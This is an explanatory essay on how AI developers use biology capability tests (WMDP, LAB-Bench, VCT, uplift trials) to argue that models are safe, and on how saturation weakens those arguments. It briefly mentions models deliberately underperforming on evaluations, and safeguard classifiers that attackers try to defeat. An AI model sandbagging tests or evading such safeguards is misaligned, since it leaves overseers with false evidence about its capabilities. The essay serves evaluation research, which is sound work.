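# Saturated biology tests and what they can show about the safety of AI models

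## How biology tests are used to argue that a model is safe

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. In biology the harm is a biological weapon, and the usual worry is that a model could help a novice, someone with a little science education and no laboratory training, do what now takes a specialist. AI developers run these tests before they release a new model and report the results in its system card, a document released with the model that covers its safety testing. For years models scored poorly, and developers cited the weak scores as evidence that the models were safe. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, now beat human experts on most of these tests, so developers can no longer rely on weak scores to make that argument.

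AI companies do most of the testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes a process in which internal teams assess what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, while outside assessors confirm or supplement that work. These assessors include government bodies such as the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and non-profits such as SecureBio, which writes biology tests. They are in a fairly weak position because, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, their access varies by developer, companies often set the scope of the testing, and nothing obliges the companies to act on the findings.

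Developers use the results of biology tests to help decide whether to release a model. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form of the commitments that leading developers have made: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer delays the model until they are. A typical X is the ability to talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Y can be expensive, since it may mean making a model refuse dangerous requests even from people who work hard to trick it, or keeping determined thieves from copying it. A developer avoids those costs if it can show that its model lacks the capability, and it usually runs the tests itself. The main question has since shifted from known weapons to novel ones. In June 2026, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as capable of helping with known weapons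 and judged, less confidently than for earlier models, that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones.

Tests vary widely in cost and realism. The cheapest are recall questions, often multiple choice, which a computer can mark in bulk. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes their main use as comparison: if a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer already considers safe, it probably needs no closer look. Troubleshooting questions come next. The evaluator describes a laboratory experiment that has gone wrong and the model has to work out why, as in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. These questions test a supposed bottleneck, a skill that experts believe novices lack and would need to make a weapon. The most expensive tests involve people. In an uplift trial, one group works with AI and another without it, and the difference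 in their results is the uplift. The most realistic trials have novices carry out a safe stand-in for the harmful work in a real laboratory.

Question sets are cheaper to run than controlled studies with people, and they are used more often. Of 18 public sources on AI and biological risk that the Frontier Model Forum listed in late 2024, 12 used question sets and 6 used controlled studies. Yet a rise in recall scores may be weak evidence about risk if attackers are held back by a lack of materials, laboratory space or practical skill. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the founding document of a group of evaluators from several countries, makes this point and adds that evidence of troubleshooting skill can support a stronger inference. It also notes that none of the methods measures biological risk directly.

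### The rule-out argument

How, then, did a quiz score come to count as evidence of safety? The reasoning runs as follows.

1. The test is clearly easier than the harmful task, so a model that could help a novice with the task would pass the test.
2. The model clearly fails the test.
3. The evaluators got the model's best performance, so the failure reflects the model and not the way they ran the test.
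4. Therefore the model cannot help a novice with the harmful task.

A rule-out test is used to argue that a model is unlikely to be able to help a novice because it fails at something easier. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the premises. In November 2024, while reviewing OpenAI's evidence on its o1-preview model, Luca Righetti, a researcher now at GovAI, an AI policy institute, reduced the check to two questions: is the test clearly easier than helping a novice, and does the model clearly fail it? The second question also covers elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or extra training, because a low score that better tools would have raised is not a clear failure.

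A recall quiz is easier than making a biological weapon, but a specialised test that challenges professional biologists may be harder than the work some weapons require. A model could fail such a test and still help a novice. The evaluators may also have tested a skill that isn't the main obstacle for an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that is bad at thinking up new threats but helps in ways that nobody tested. It also points out that an attacker could combine two models, one good at ideas and one good at execution, each of which would fail alone.

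Judging whether a model has clearly failed a test requires a standard for comparison, in practice an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same questions. Righetti compares two such baselines. Human experts scored 79% on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about faults in laboratory procedures, and 38% on BioLP-bench, which tests a similar skill. A model that scored 40% would clearly fail the first test but match the experts on the second, so readers of a system card that gave only the 40% score could not tell whether the model had failed. Using an expert baseline also assumes that a novice is not yet dangerous if their model performs well below expert level.

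*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, includes a sample answer for developers to copy. In its hypothetical example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has this ability, and calls for more testing. The example treats the two results differently because a multiple-choice quiz is much easier than helping someone at a lab bench.

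The premise that outsiders find hardest to check is that the tests drew out the model's full ability. A model that refuses to answer scores zero even if it could have answered correctly, so developers test versions with weaker safety training. NTI notes that running a model at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort can also change its score, and that reports do not always give the setting. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in the original benchmark. After another team gave the same model a better set-up, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

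Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Applied strictly, this would mean that no test could rule out a dangerous capability. For deliberate misuse, however, they accept a weaker standard, under which evaluators need only get more out of the model than an attacker could. This seems achievable when the attackers are amateurs, particularly if the evaluators have versions of the model that the public lacks. It is much harder to argue that the standard has been met when the attacker is a state, or when anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make it up).

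### The argument in numbers

The figures here are invented, and they treat models as simply dangerous or harmless. Suppose an evaluator starts out with a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would fail the test 2% of the time, and a harmless one 80% of the time. Now picture 1,000 such models, 100 of them dangerous. Among the dangerous ones 2 fail, and among the harmless ones 720 do. The chance that a failing model is dangerous is therefore

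(0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.002 / 0.722 ≈ 0.3%.

That is a large drop from 10%, which is why weak scores were good evidence of safety. A pass is less conclusive. The models that pass include 98 dangerous ones and 180 harmless ones, so a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous to about 35%, which means it is still probably harmless.

Next suppose that harmless models get better at biology until they also pass 98% of the time. The passes now come from 98 dangerous models and 882 harmless ones, so a model that passes has a 10% chance of being dangerous, which was the evaluator's starting estimate. A model that fails also has a 10% chance, because the failures come from 2 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones. The test is now saturated, meaning that it no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. A pass doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but a failure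 no longer lowers the evaluator's estimate.

Poor elicitation weakens the test in a different way. If evaluators running the original test draw out so little of dangerous models' ability that these models fail 30% of the time, then 30 of the 750 models that fail are dangerous. A model that fails now has a 4% chance of being dangerous, about fourteen times the original figure. The published score would not show whether the elicitation was good or poor.

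### Righetti's case for harder tests

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) made the argument about passing before models had passed most of the tests. The essay imagines a chief executive who wants to know whether the company's latest model is dangerous. The model's knowledge puts it in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad contestants, but sceptics reply that anyone could look those facts up. The executive then turns to harder questions that a web search cannot answer. On a test of this kind run by the UK AI Safety Institute, models did as well as biology PhD students who had an hour per question and free use of the internet. That was still a test of knowledge, and laboratory work also requires adapting a procedure to one's own equipment and finding out why it failed. On troubleshooting questions from FutureHouse, an AI-for-science organisation, models of the time fell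 well short of PhD researchers, so the executive in the essay can feel reassured and release the model.

If next year's model passes the troubleshooting test as well, a layperson might still not know what to ask, or might lack the tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down, such as handling tiny volumes of liquid accurately) to act on a good answer. If a laboratory trial showed that AI helped laypeople despite these obstacles, Righetti expected three more objections. The trial might have used a mild virus that is easier to make than a dangerous one. It might have given people a proper laboratory, while a terrorist would have a garage. And the biological work is only one of several barriers to an attack.

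Each of those objections is reasonable, but together they give the tests what the essay calls "a weird one-directionality". Failing a test suggests that a model is safe, but passing doesn't settle whether it is dangerous, so companies respond to each pass by writing a slightly harder test. Righetti thought there wouldn't be enough time for this gradual process. The Institute had seen models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, and company executives were predicting extremely powerful models within a couple of years. If they were right, models might match experts on every existing test as soon as 2025 or 2026, while decision-makers still found the evidence too thin to justify a pause or other costly measures. The forecast about test scores has held up well. It may also become impossible to keep writing harder tests, because experts write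 the questions and supply the answers. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* observes that once models outperform the best scientists, nobody can write the answer key in the old way.

Righetti instead proposed starting from the test that would convince people and working backwards. The proposed test is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half have AI mentors and half have only the internet. Everyone gets $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory with about as much equipment as a garage. They must find the procedure, buy the equipment and learn the manual skills without other help. Anyone who succeeds receives a large payment. Righetti conceded that this exact design might be impractical or unethical, and suggested modifying it to use a deliberately defective virus, an expert supervisor who could step in, and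 a trusted team for the most hazardous steps. Researchers have since run a similar trial.

The essay appeared on the blog *Planned Obsolescence* on 20 August 2024, though people sometimes date it to 2025. In 2025, Righetti came closest to restating it in the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, on which Righetti was the corresponding author. They ask developers to state which scores would show that a model has a capability and which would rule it out, but they do not repeat the essay's call for a decisive trial.

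### Tests that could show danger

The proposed trial is meant as a rule-in test, which is hard and realistic enough that success is strong evidence of danger. A few months later, Karnofsky arrived at a similar idea, "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision. A model that passes one might still be harmless in the real world, but no harder test would remain, so Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. Cheaper tests can still serve as prerequisites, because there is no need to run the limit eval on a model that fails at something it requires.

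A test harder than the harmful task can show that a model is dangerous, because a model that helps a novice do the harder job could presumably help with the easier one. But a model that fails the test may still be able to help with the harmful task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dangerous models pass such a test 30% of the time and harmless ones 1%. If the chance that a model is dangerous starts at 10%, a pass raises it to 77%, while a failure lowers it only to 7%. A developer that replaced its easy tests with ones like this and kept citing failures as reassurance would be making a worse argument than before.

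Only a test about as difficult as the harmful task could provide good evidence of danger if passed and of safety if failed. Righetti's trial comes closer to that than any quiz, but its results would still be imperfect evidence. The virus in the trial may be easier to make than a dangerous one, so a success would be weaker evidence of danger. A failure would also be weaker evidence of safety, because a patient group could spend more than the trial's three months and $50,000.

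One reader of the essay asked what would follow if both groups did well. Righetti answered that this would be bad news, but that AI would not be making the difference, so safeguards on models probably wouldn't reduce the risk. That seems right for the task in the trial. If 60% of people succeed with AI and 60% without it, uplift is zero, and the remedy must come from somewhere other than the model, however alarming the 60% may be. But AI could still make a difference on harder tasks. If most people can make the virus with a search engine, AI has little room to help, and the trial would have the same defect as a saturated quiz.

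The lack of an agreed pass mark is a harder problem, which Righetti raises in the essay's notes. There is no agreement on whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%, or on who counts as a non-expert. An early OpenAI study treated a mark of 8 out of 10 from an expert grader as a sign of increased concern, but acknowledged that this figure was fairly arbitrary. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports an emerging consensus among developers on one core threshold, but it is easier to agree on which capability is worrying than on the score that reveals it. The right score also depends on facts that no trial can supply, such as how many people would ever try. An extra 5% of novices succeeding matters far more if thousands of people would try than if only three would.

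Such a trial can still be informative, since some results would persuade almost anyone. Examples are a large trial in which nobody in either group succeeds, or one in which only a handful of participants succeed without AI and most succeed with it. Results between these extremes are harder to interpret, and a developer with a product to release would be deciding what its own result means. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to set the thresholds before running the test and to disclose whether they did. A threshold set in advance can still be wrong, but the developer will not have chosen it after seeing the model's score.

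## What saturation means and which biology tests have reached it

Nobody can check directly whether a test still separates dangerous models from harmless ones, because nobody knows for certain which models are dangerous. People therefore judge saturation from the scores, and they use the word in two ways. Some call a test saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) uses the word this way, for the point where a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked by computer) no longer distinguishes the top models from one another. Others call a test saturated when models could still improve a lot but already score so far above human experts that a developer can't use the test to rule anything out.

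The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is hard to classify because the best models score far above virologists but still get more than a third of the questions wrong. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 called VCT saturated because the model had beaten the expert baseline. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, thought this was probably a mistake, because the top score was then 43.8% and they found it implausible that half the questions were too flawed for any model to get right. The top score has since risen to about 61%, so models did still have room to improve on the test.

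But Anthropic had a point too. If a developer tried to keep the rule-out by raising the pass mark to 80%, which every current model would fail, it would have to explain why a model needs 80% to help a novice when practising virologists, who can certainly teach novices, score about 22%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It lists VCT as unsaturated, but in the common danger threshold it sketches for AI companies, expert-level performance on VCT is only a precondition. Models already meet that precondition, so no one can use it to decide when to act.

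### What the common tests ask

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI developers had published about their biology testing. Four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing showing whether they had done any. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and the same three sets appeared repeatedly.

One was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, 1,273 of them on biology. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a public measure of hazardous knowledge. To avoid revealing such knowledge, they asked about material that is closely related to it or leads up to it. They also wanted a way to check whether developers had succeeded in removing hazardous knowledge from a model. They warned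 that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to put the facts together. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions read like a science quiz.

FutureHouse's LAB-Bench covers everyday research tasks such as finding a result in a paper, reading a figure, looking up a database entry or planning an experiment with DNA. For its ProtocolQA section, the question writers took published laboratory procedures and introduced an error into each. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble real ones and point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

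VCT's questions are about experiments that have gone wrong in ways familiar to working virologists. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image. In the version SecureBio prefers, a model must pick every correct statement from a list and none of the wrong ones, which makes lucky guesses rare. SecureBio left out a small amount of material that it considered too hazardous.

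According to Ho and Berg, by June 2025 models had gone from below expert level to near-perfect scores on most public biology question sets in a little over two years. They judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, with VCT the exception. However, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that, while scores on several parts of LAB-Bench are near saturation or better than human, its database questions remain difficult for current models.

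Virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median virologist, and it was released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the test. So VCT could never have supported a rule-out for the leading models, at least by the usual comparison with experts.

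Virologists scored only 22% on these questions, even though virologists wrote them. Each answer key records what a few experts agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that individual virologists are worse than expected at guessing what their colleagues would agree on. Models do this well, perhaps because they have absorbed advice scattered across the field. A model that beats the baseline has outscored virologists working alone. They might score higher if they could ask several colleagues for advice, as people in a laboratory normally do.

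### Scores at the end of 2026

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the most recent figures. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio now puts the expert baseline at 21.6%. The model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a revision that makes it harder to find the answer through shortcuts, such as patterns in how people word correct and incorrect options. Because its score did not drop, the model probably did not rely heavily on the shortcuts that SecureBio removed.

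GPT-6.2 Astra's other results were mixed. It did slightly better than earlier models on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but worse on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and on World-Class Biology, which asks about things that only a handful of specialists know. It remained far above the median expert on all of them, and SecureBio saw no step change in biological ability. Scores on World-Class Biology had jumped a few months earlier. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat every individual human expert on each of the four tests SecureBio used.

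These scores leave out questions that the model refused to answer, so the public version with all its safeguards would give less help than the scores imply. Leaving out refusals can also distort comparisons between models. A model that answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 24 right scores 60%, the same as a model that answers all 100 and gets 60 right, even though the 40 may be easier or harder than the rest. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its tests.

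### What a high score leaves open

The most common objection to these tests concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) divides this into several questions, two of which matter most here. The first is whether the test covers the right subject. VCT does fairly well on this, since working virologists chose problems they had encountered. The second is whether scores predict what happens outside the test, which they may not do even if the test gives the same score every time. Problems with construct validity are widespread in AI. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmarks, many of which relied on unclear or disputed definitions of what they measured.

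There is little evidence on whether biology test scores predict a model's potential for harm. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends such tests but concedes that this link is poorly understood. VCT questions give the model a clear description of a failed experiment, often with a photograph, which a novice might be unable to supply. SecureBio answers that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can teach a novice enough for expert advice to become useful. That is plausible, but a question set can't test it because no novices take part.

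A model may also score well because the questions and answers were in its training data, even if it cannot solve new problems of the same kind. To guard against this, test makers keep some questions private and add unusual strings of text to the test files that can reveal whether a model was trained on them. A high score on a test that has been public for years is less trustworthy than the same score on a private one.

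Errors in the answer key can put a test's ceiling well below 100%. If the key is wrong for 10% of the questions, a model that knows the subject perfectly will score about 90%. Nobody has established what VCT's ceiling is. SecureBio found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. It has also found that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree with one another, even on topics they consider uncontroversial.

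Sceptics also point to physical barriers, namely the need for hands-on skill and for a well-equipped laboratory, which is hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, which virologists don't treat as the main obstacle, and they note that quite a few people already have access to laboratories. Still, the tests they reviewed hardly addressed either barrier. They concluded that the scores were not strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but did make the possibility hard to dismiss.

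Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a series of stages and multiply the chances of getting through each. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a novice has a 50% chance of producing a workable plan and, given a plan, a 2% chance of completing the physical work, the overall chance is 1%. A model that makes planning certain to succeed can only double this, to 2%. A model that instead raised the chance of completing the physical work to 20% would raise the overall chance to 10%. Most question sets relate to planning and advice, where models already do very well and further gains matter least. But the physical stages may be less of a barrier than they look. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker with several ways through a stage needs only one to work, and that laboratory automation is turning some manual tasks into software tasks.

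A single score can't measure every step in the chain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from mistakes separately, and reporting separate results for novices and trained people.

### What saturated tests can still show

A saturated test still has uses. WMDP is saturated for frontier models, but a small model's failure on it suggests that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Evaluators can also use the test to check whether a developer has removed hazardous knowledge from a model. And if a new frontier model did badly on easy questions, evaluators would have reason to ask whether it was refusing to answer or deliberately underperforming.

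Questions within a test also saturate at different rates. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many tasks provided no further information about the models, while others still distinguished between them, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. An average score can hide this, since two models scoring 94% and 96% may differ mainly on the few questions that are still informative.

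SecureBio's main reply to the complaint about saturation is that generations of tests overlap. If evaluators give an old test to models A and B, and a harder one to B and C, they can compare A with C through B, even if A would score near zero on the new test and C near 100% on the old one. SecureBio now combines its results into a single index of biological ability and publishes it on a dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years.

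This keeps models comparable, but it doesn't measure how dangerous any of them is. That would require linking the scores to results from people. SecureBio suggests reviewing the records of a laboratory trial, identifying where AI helped or failed the participants, and checking whether a benchmark shows the same strengths and weaknesses. If it does, evaluators could run the benchmark on every new model for a small fraction of the cost of a new trial. The idea is sensible, though it depends on trials large enough to show which failures mattered.

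### Harder successors

The simplest remedy for a saturated test is to write a harder version. LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks, and models score 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the matching parts of the original. It requires written answers where LAB-Bench used multiple choice, and some tasks also require the model to find the right paper or read a file. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop largely to these changes. The new test can again show which model is the better research assistant. A low score is weak evidence of safety, though, because a model that struggles to find a table in a patent might still give a novice good advice.

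Other tests have the model work as an agent, using software tools and carrying out many steps by itself. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had agents design fragments of DNA and write programs for a laboratory robot, and compared them with biologists who could also program. On the design task, the biologists averaged 33% and the eight models scored between 70% and 100%. On the robot task, the biologists averaged 20% and the models scored between 51% and 100%. In a real laboratory, an older model, o4-mini-high, wrote programs that assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts, with a human passing on the error messages.

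This is better evidence that models can do useful work than a quiz is, but some of the tasks had already reached their ceiling when Liu and colleagues published them. The human baseline is also weak, because only 12 biologists attempted the design task and 9 the robot task. Some lost marks on the design task through programming mistakes, though they would normally have used a dedicated design tool for that work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the format probably understated what the experts could do, and that agents can do well on these tasks mostly by writing code.

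In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, an agent rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it, and the score compares the rebuilt tool's performance with the original's. Scores can exceed 100% because a rebuilt tool can outperform the original. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 78% and 107%, depending on the task. The test shows that a model can finish a long technical project, but when scores are that high, a developer can't cite failure on the test as evidence that the model is safe.

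OpenAI has also tried tests where memorised answers are no use. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and the model estimates how likely each experiment was to support a hypothesis. Because the results are unpublished and come from experiments, the test avoids both leaks and disputes among experts. But with only 21 results, a model with a true accuracy of 60% could easily score anywhere from 40% to 80% if evaluators simply marked each prediction right or wrong. In EUREKA-Bench, models develop new prediction methods for computational biology, and OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately.

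The most ambitious of the new tests simulates laboratory work. Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to plan and run several weeks of experiments on three harmless organisms, operating simulated instruments and recovering from its own mistakes without human help. This test measures abilities that question sets miss. However, the simulated facility was advanced and well equipped, very unlike a garage where a novice might work. OpenAI also says it does not yet know what result should cause concern.

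None of these tests restores the ability to rule out that a model could help novices, because a novice following a known method may not need a model that can invent new algorithms or predict unpublished results. Tests like Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench could be more useful for ruling out help with novel weapons, which plausibly requires originality, if someone can show which scores count as failure. Anterola and colleagues looked for a biology test that was unsaturated, accepted across companies and relevant to the whole path to an attack, and found none.

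### A risk forecast tied to VCT

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what a high VCT score means for the risk of an epidemic. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, they surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records. They asked for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on VCT.

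Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had reached it by April 2025. Newer models score much higher.

The experts' 1.5% forecast can't be taken as the current risk, because they thought this achievement was years away and may have pictured a much more capable model than o3. On learning that a model had already managed it, someone could reasonably decide that the test was less demanding than it looked. The results of a later survey fit this reading. Some months after o3 had met the condition, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, and it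 fell to 0.2% after they learned that AI had helped novices less than expected in a laboratory trial. The two surveys had different panels and slightly different questions, and some people in the later one may not have known about o3's score. Even so, the fivefold increase that experts had predicted did not appear in the forecasts made after a model had met the condition.

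## What developers conclude from the tests in their system cards

When OpenAI released its o1-preview model in September 2024, it used question sets to argue that the model was safe. The company accepted that o1-preview was better than a search engine at helping trained experts plan a biological attack, and raised the model's risk rating from low to medium. But it said the model could not meaningfully help a novice, because making a biological weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that models cannot replace. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that could help novices would have been rated "high", and the company could not have released it without extra safeguards.

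OpenAI was developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory that would have checked the claim directly, but it released the model before the test had finished. In the meantime, it relied on three multiple-choice tests. In a November 2024 review, Righetti asked whether each test was easy enough and whether the model had clearly failed it.

OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, slightly above the 79% scored by experts who could use the internet. OpenAI did not mention the experts' score. Righetti thought ProtocolQA was easy enough that a clear failure would have been solid evidence of safety, but the model did not fail.

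OpenAI had commissioned another test, on tacit knowledge, from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. A nearly finished version of o1-preview scored 69%, about two points more than the older GPT-4o. OpenAI reported no expert score, so readers couldn't tell whether 69% was a failure. Righetti pointed out that it might be close to the highest achievable score, since hard multiple-choice tests often contain mistakes. In one widely used general test, only 43% of the virology questions were free of errors. OpenAI has since published an expert score of 80% for what appears to be the same test, based on the experts' most common answer to each question. This suggests that o1-preview scored lower than the experts as a group, but it may still have matched a typical expert working alone.

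The model scored clearly below experts only on Cloning Scenarios, a set of puzzles about combining pieces of DNA. It scored 39%, experts scored 60%, and guessing would have scored 20%. But the other premise, that the test is easier than the harmful task, is doubtful here, because experts need specialised software and 10 to 60 minutes for each question, and making some weapons involves no work of this kind.

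It is also doubtful that the test showed o1-preview's full ability, because the experts could use software and work in stages, while the model had to answer in one attempt without tools. The US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview and other models tools that included DNA software, and found no clear effect on their cloning scores. But a model's score can also understate how much it helps a person. On a different OpenAI test, with long written answers, novices scored 20–30% using the internet and 50–70% using GPT-4o, although GPT-4o alone seems to have scored about zero. Righetti took these figures from separate OpenAI reports and warned that the questions or the marking may have changed between them.

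Righetti concluded that the published tests could not show whether o1-preview was dangerous, and that OpenAI might not know either. Righetti also credited the company with publishing enough to make the criticism possible.

### "We cannot rule it out"

In May 2025, Anthropic stopped claiming that its best model could not significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use a biological weapon. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers tests ranging from recall questions to red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of a model. Anthropic could not use the results to rule out that Opus 4 would provide such help. It therefore released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, and called this a "precautionary and provisional action".

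OpenAI soon did something similar in its *ChatGPT agent* system card, treating the product as having High capability in biology, the level at which a model can help novices, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence of this. It made the same decision for the main reasoning model in its *GPT-5* system card. By August 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI were also saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

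The developers had lost their evidence that the models were safe, but they had not found that any model was dangerous, because no model had succeeded on a rule-in test.

Developers can still reasonably act on the weaker conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that protecting a model causes a loss of 1 unit whether or not the model is dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous model unprotected causes a loss of 50. If the protections work, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. A developer could think its model was probably harmless and still be right to protect it. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified for much the same reason. By this reasoning, a saturated test is enough to justify safeguards, but not enough to justify telling the public that the model can help build weapons.

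### What the 2025 reports left out

One of Anthropic's main pieces of evidence on Opus 4 was a text-based uplift trial about acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement over people using only the internet would indicate significant additional risk. Ho and Berg could not work out what this meant, because the internet group scored 25% and five times that is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible improvement is fourfold and no model could reach the threshold. The threshold might make sense on a scale that runs past 100%, but Anthropic did not give the range or publish the marking scheme. It acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in the trial would translate into the real world, and said its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

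Anthropic had disclosed the most about its tests. Ho and Berg counted ten biology evaluations for its Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Since each company designed many of its own tests, outsiders could not tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial.

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, made the broader complaint that models often appeared to do well on the tests, and the companies then called them safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. Yet o3 had matched or beaten the experts on most of its biology tests, and OpenAI did not say what further result would have led it to conclude that the model could help novices. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently get users through the key bottlenecks.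 It published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison, so readers could not tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought that an expert-level model would be safe.

Anthropic's case for releasing Sonnet 4, a smaller model, alongside Opus 4 but without its stricter protections had a similar gap. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but if Opus 4 might be well past the danger point, a somewhat weaker model might be past it too. When evaluating an earlier model, Anthropic had also said that the LAB-Bench evaluation was saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that the new models were below the threshold on that evaluation, without mentioning the earlier statement.

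Stein-Perlman also suspected that companies were eliciting less capability from their models than users would. In the clearest example, DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. The first figure alone would have greatly understated what the model could do for a user willing to try several times.

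STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin, Righetti and their colleagues, is meant to address omissions like these. Following the standard would have exposed an unreachable threshold before anyone relied on it, though it would not have made the tests harder.

### Claims that rest on safeguards

A developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or that the model is safe even if it has one. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman observed that, on biology, the leading companies had moved to the second argument. They now had to show that extremists could not get dangerous help through the companies' services, or steal the model's weights and run it themselves.

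Anthropic and OpenAI described classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous answers) and published decent evidence that these were hard to defeat, though Stein-Perlman did not think either company had made a complete case. DeepMind gave almost no detail about its safeguards, and xAI said only that it had "filters". The companies' claims about preventing model theft were weaker. Anthropic said it was protected against organised criminals, but shortly before its own security standard took effect, it had changed the standard to no longer require protection against many insiders. Stein-Perlman found DeepMind's more modest security claim believable but thought that level of protection was too low.

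The change in argument did not make the companies' claims easier to check. A sceptic could previously compare a test score with an expert baseline, but few outsiders can test whether a company's servers would withstand a break-in.

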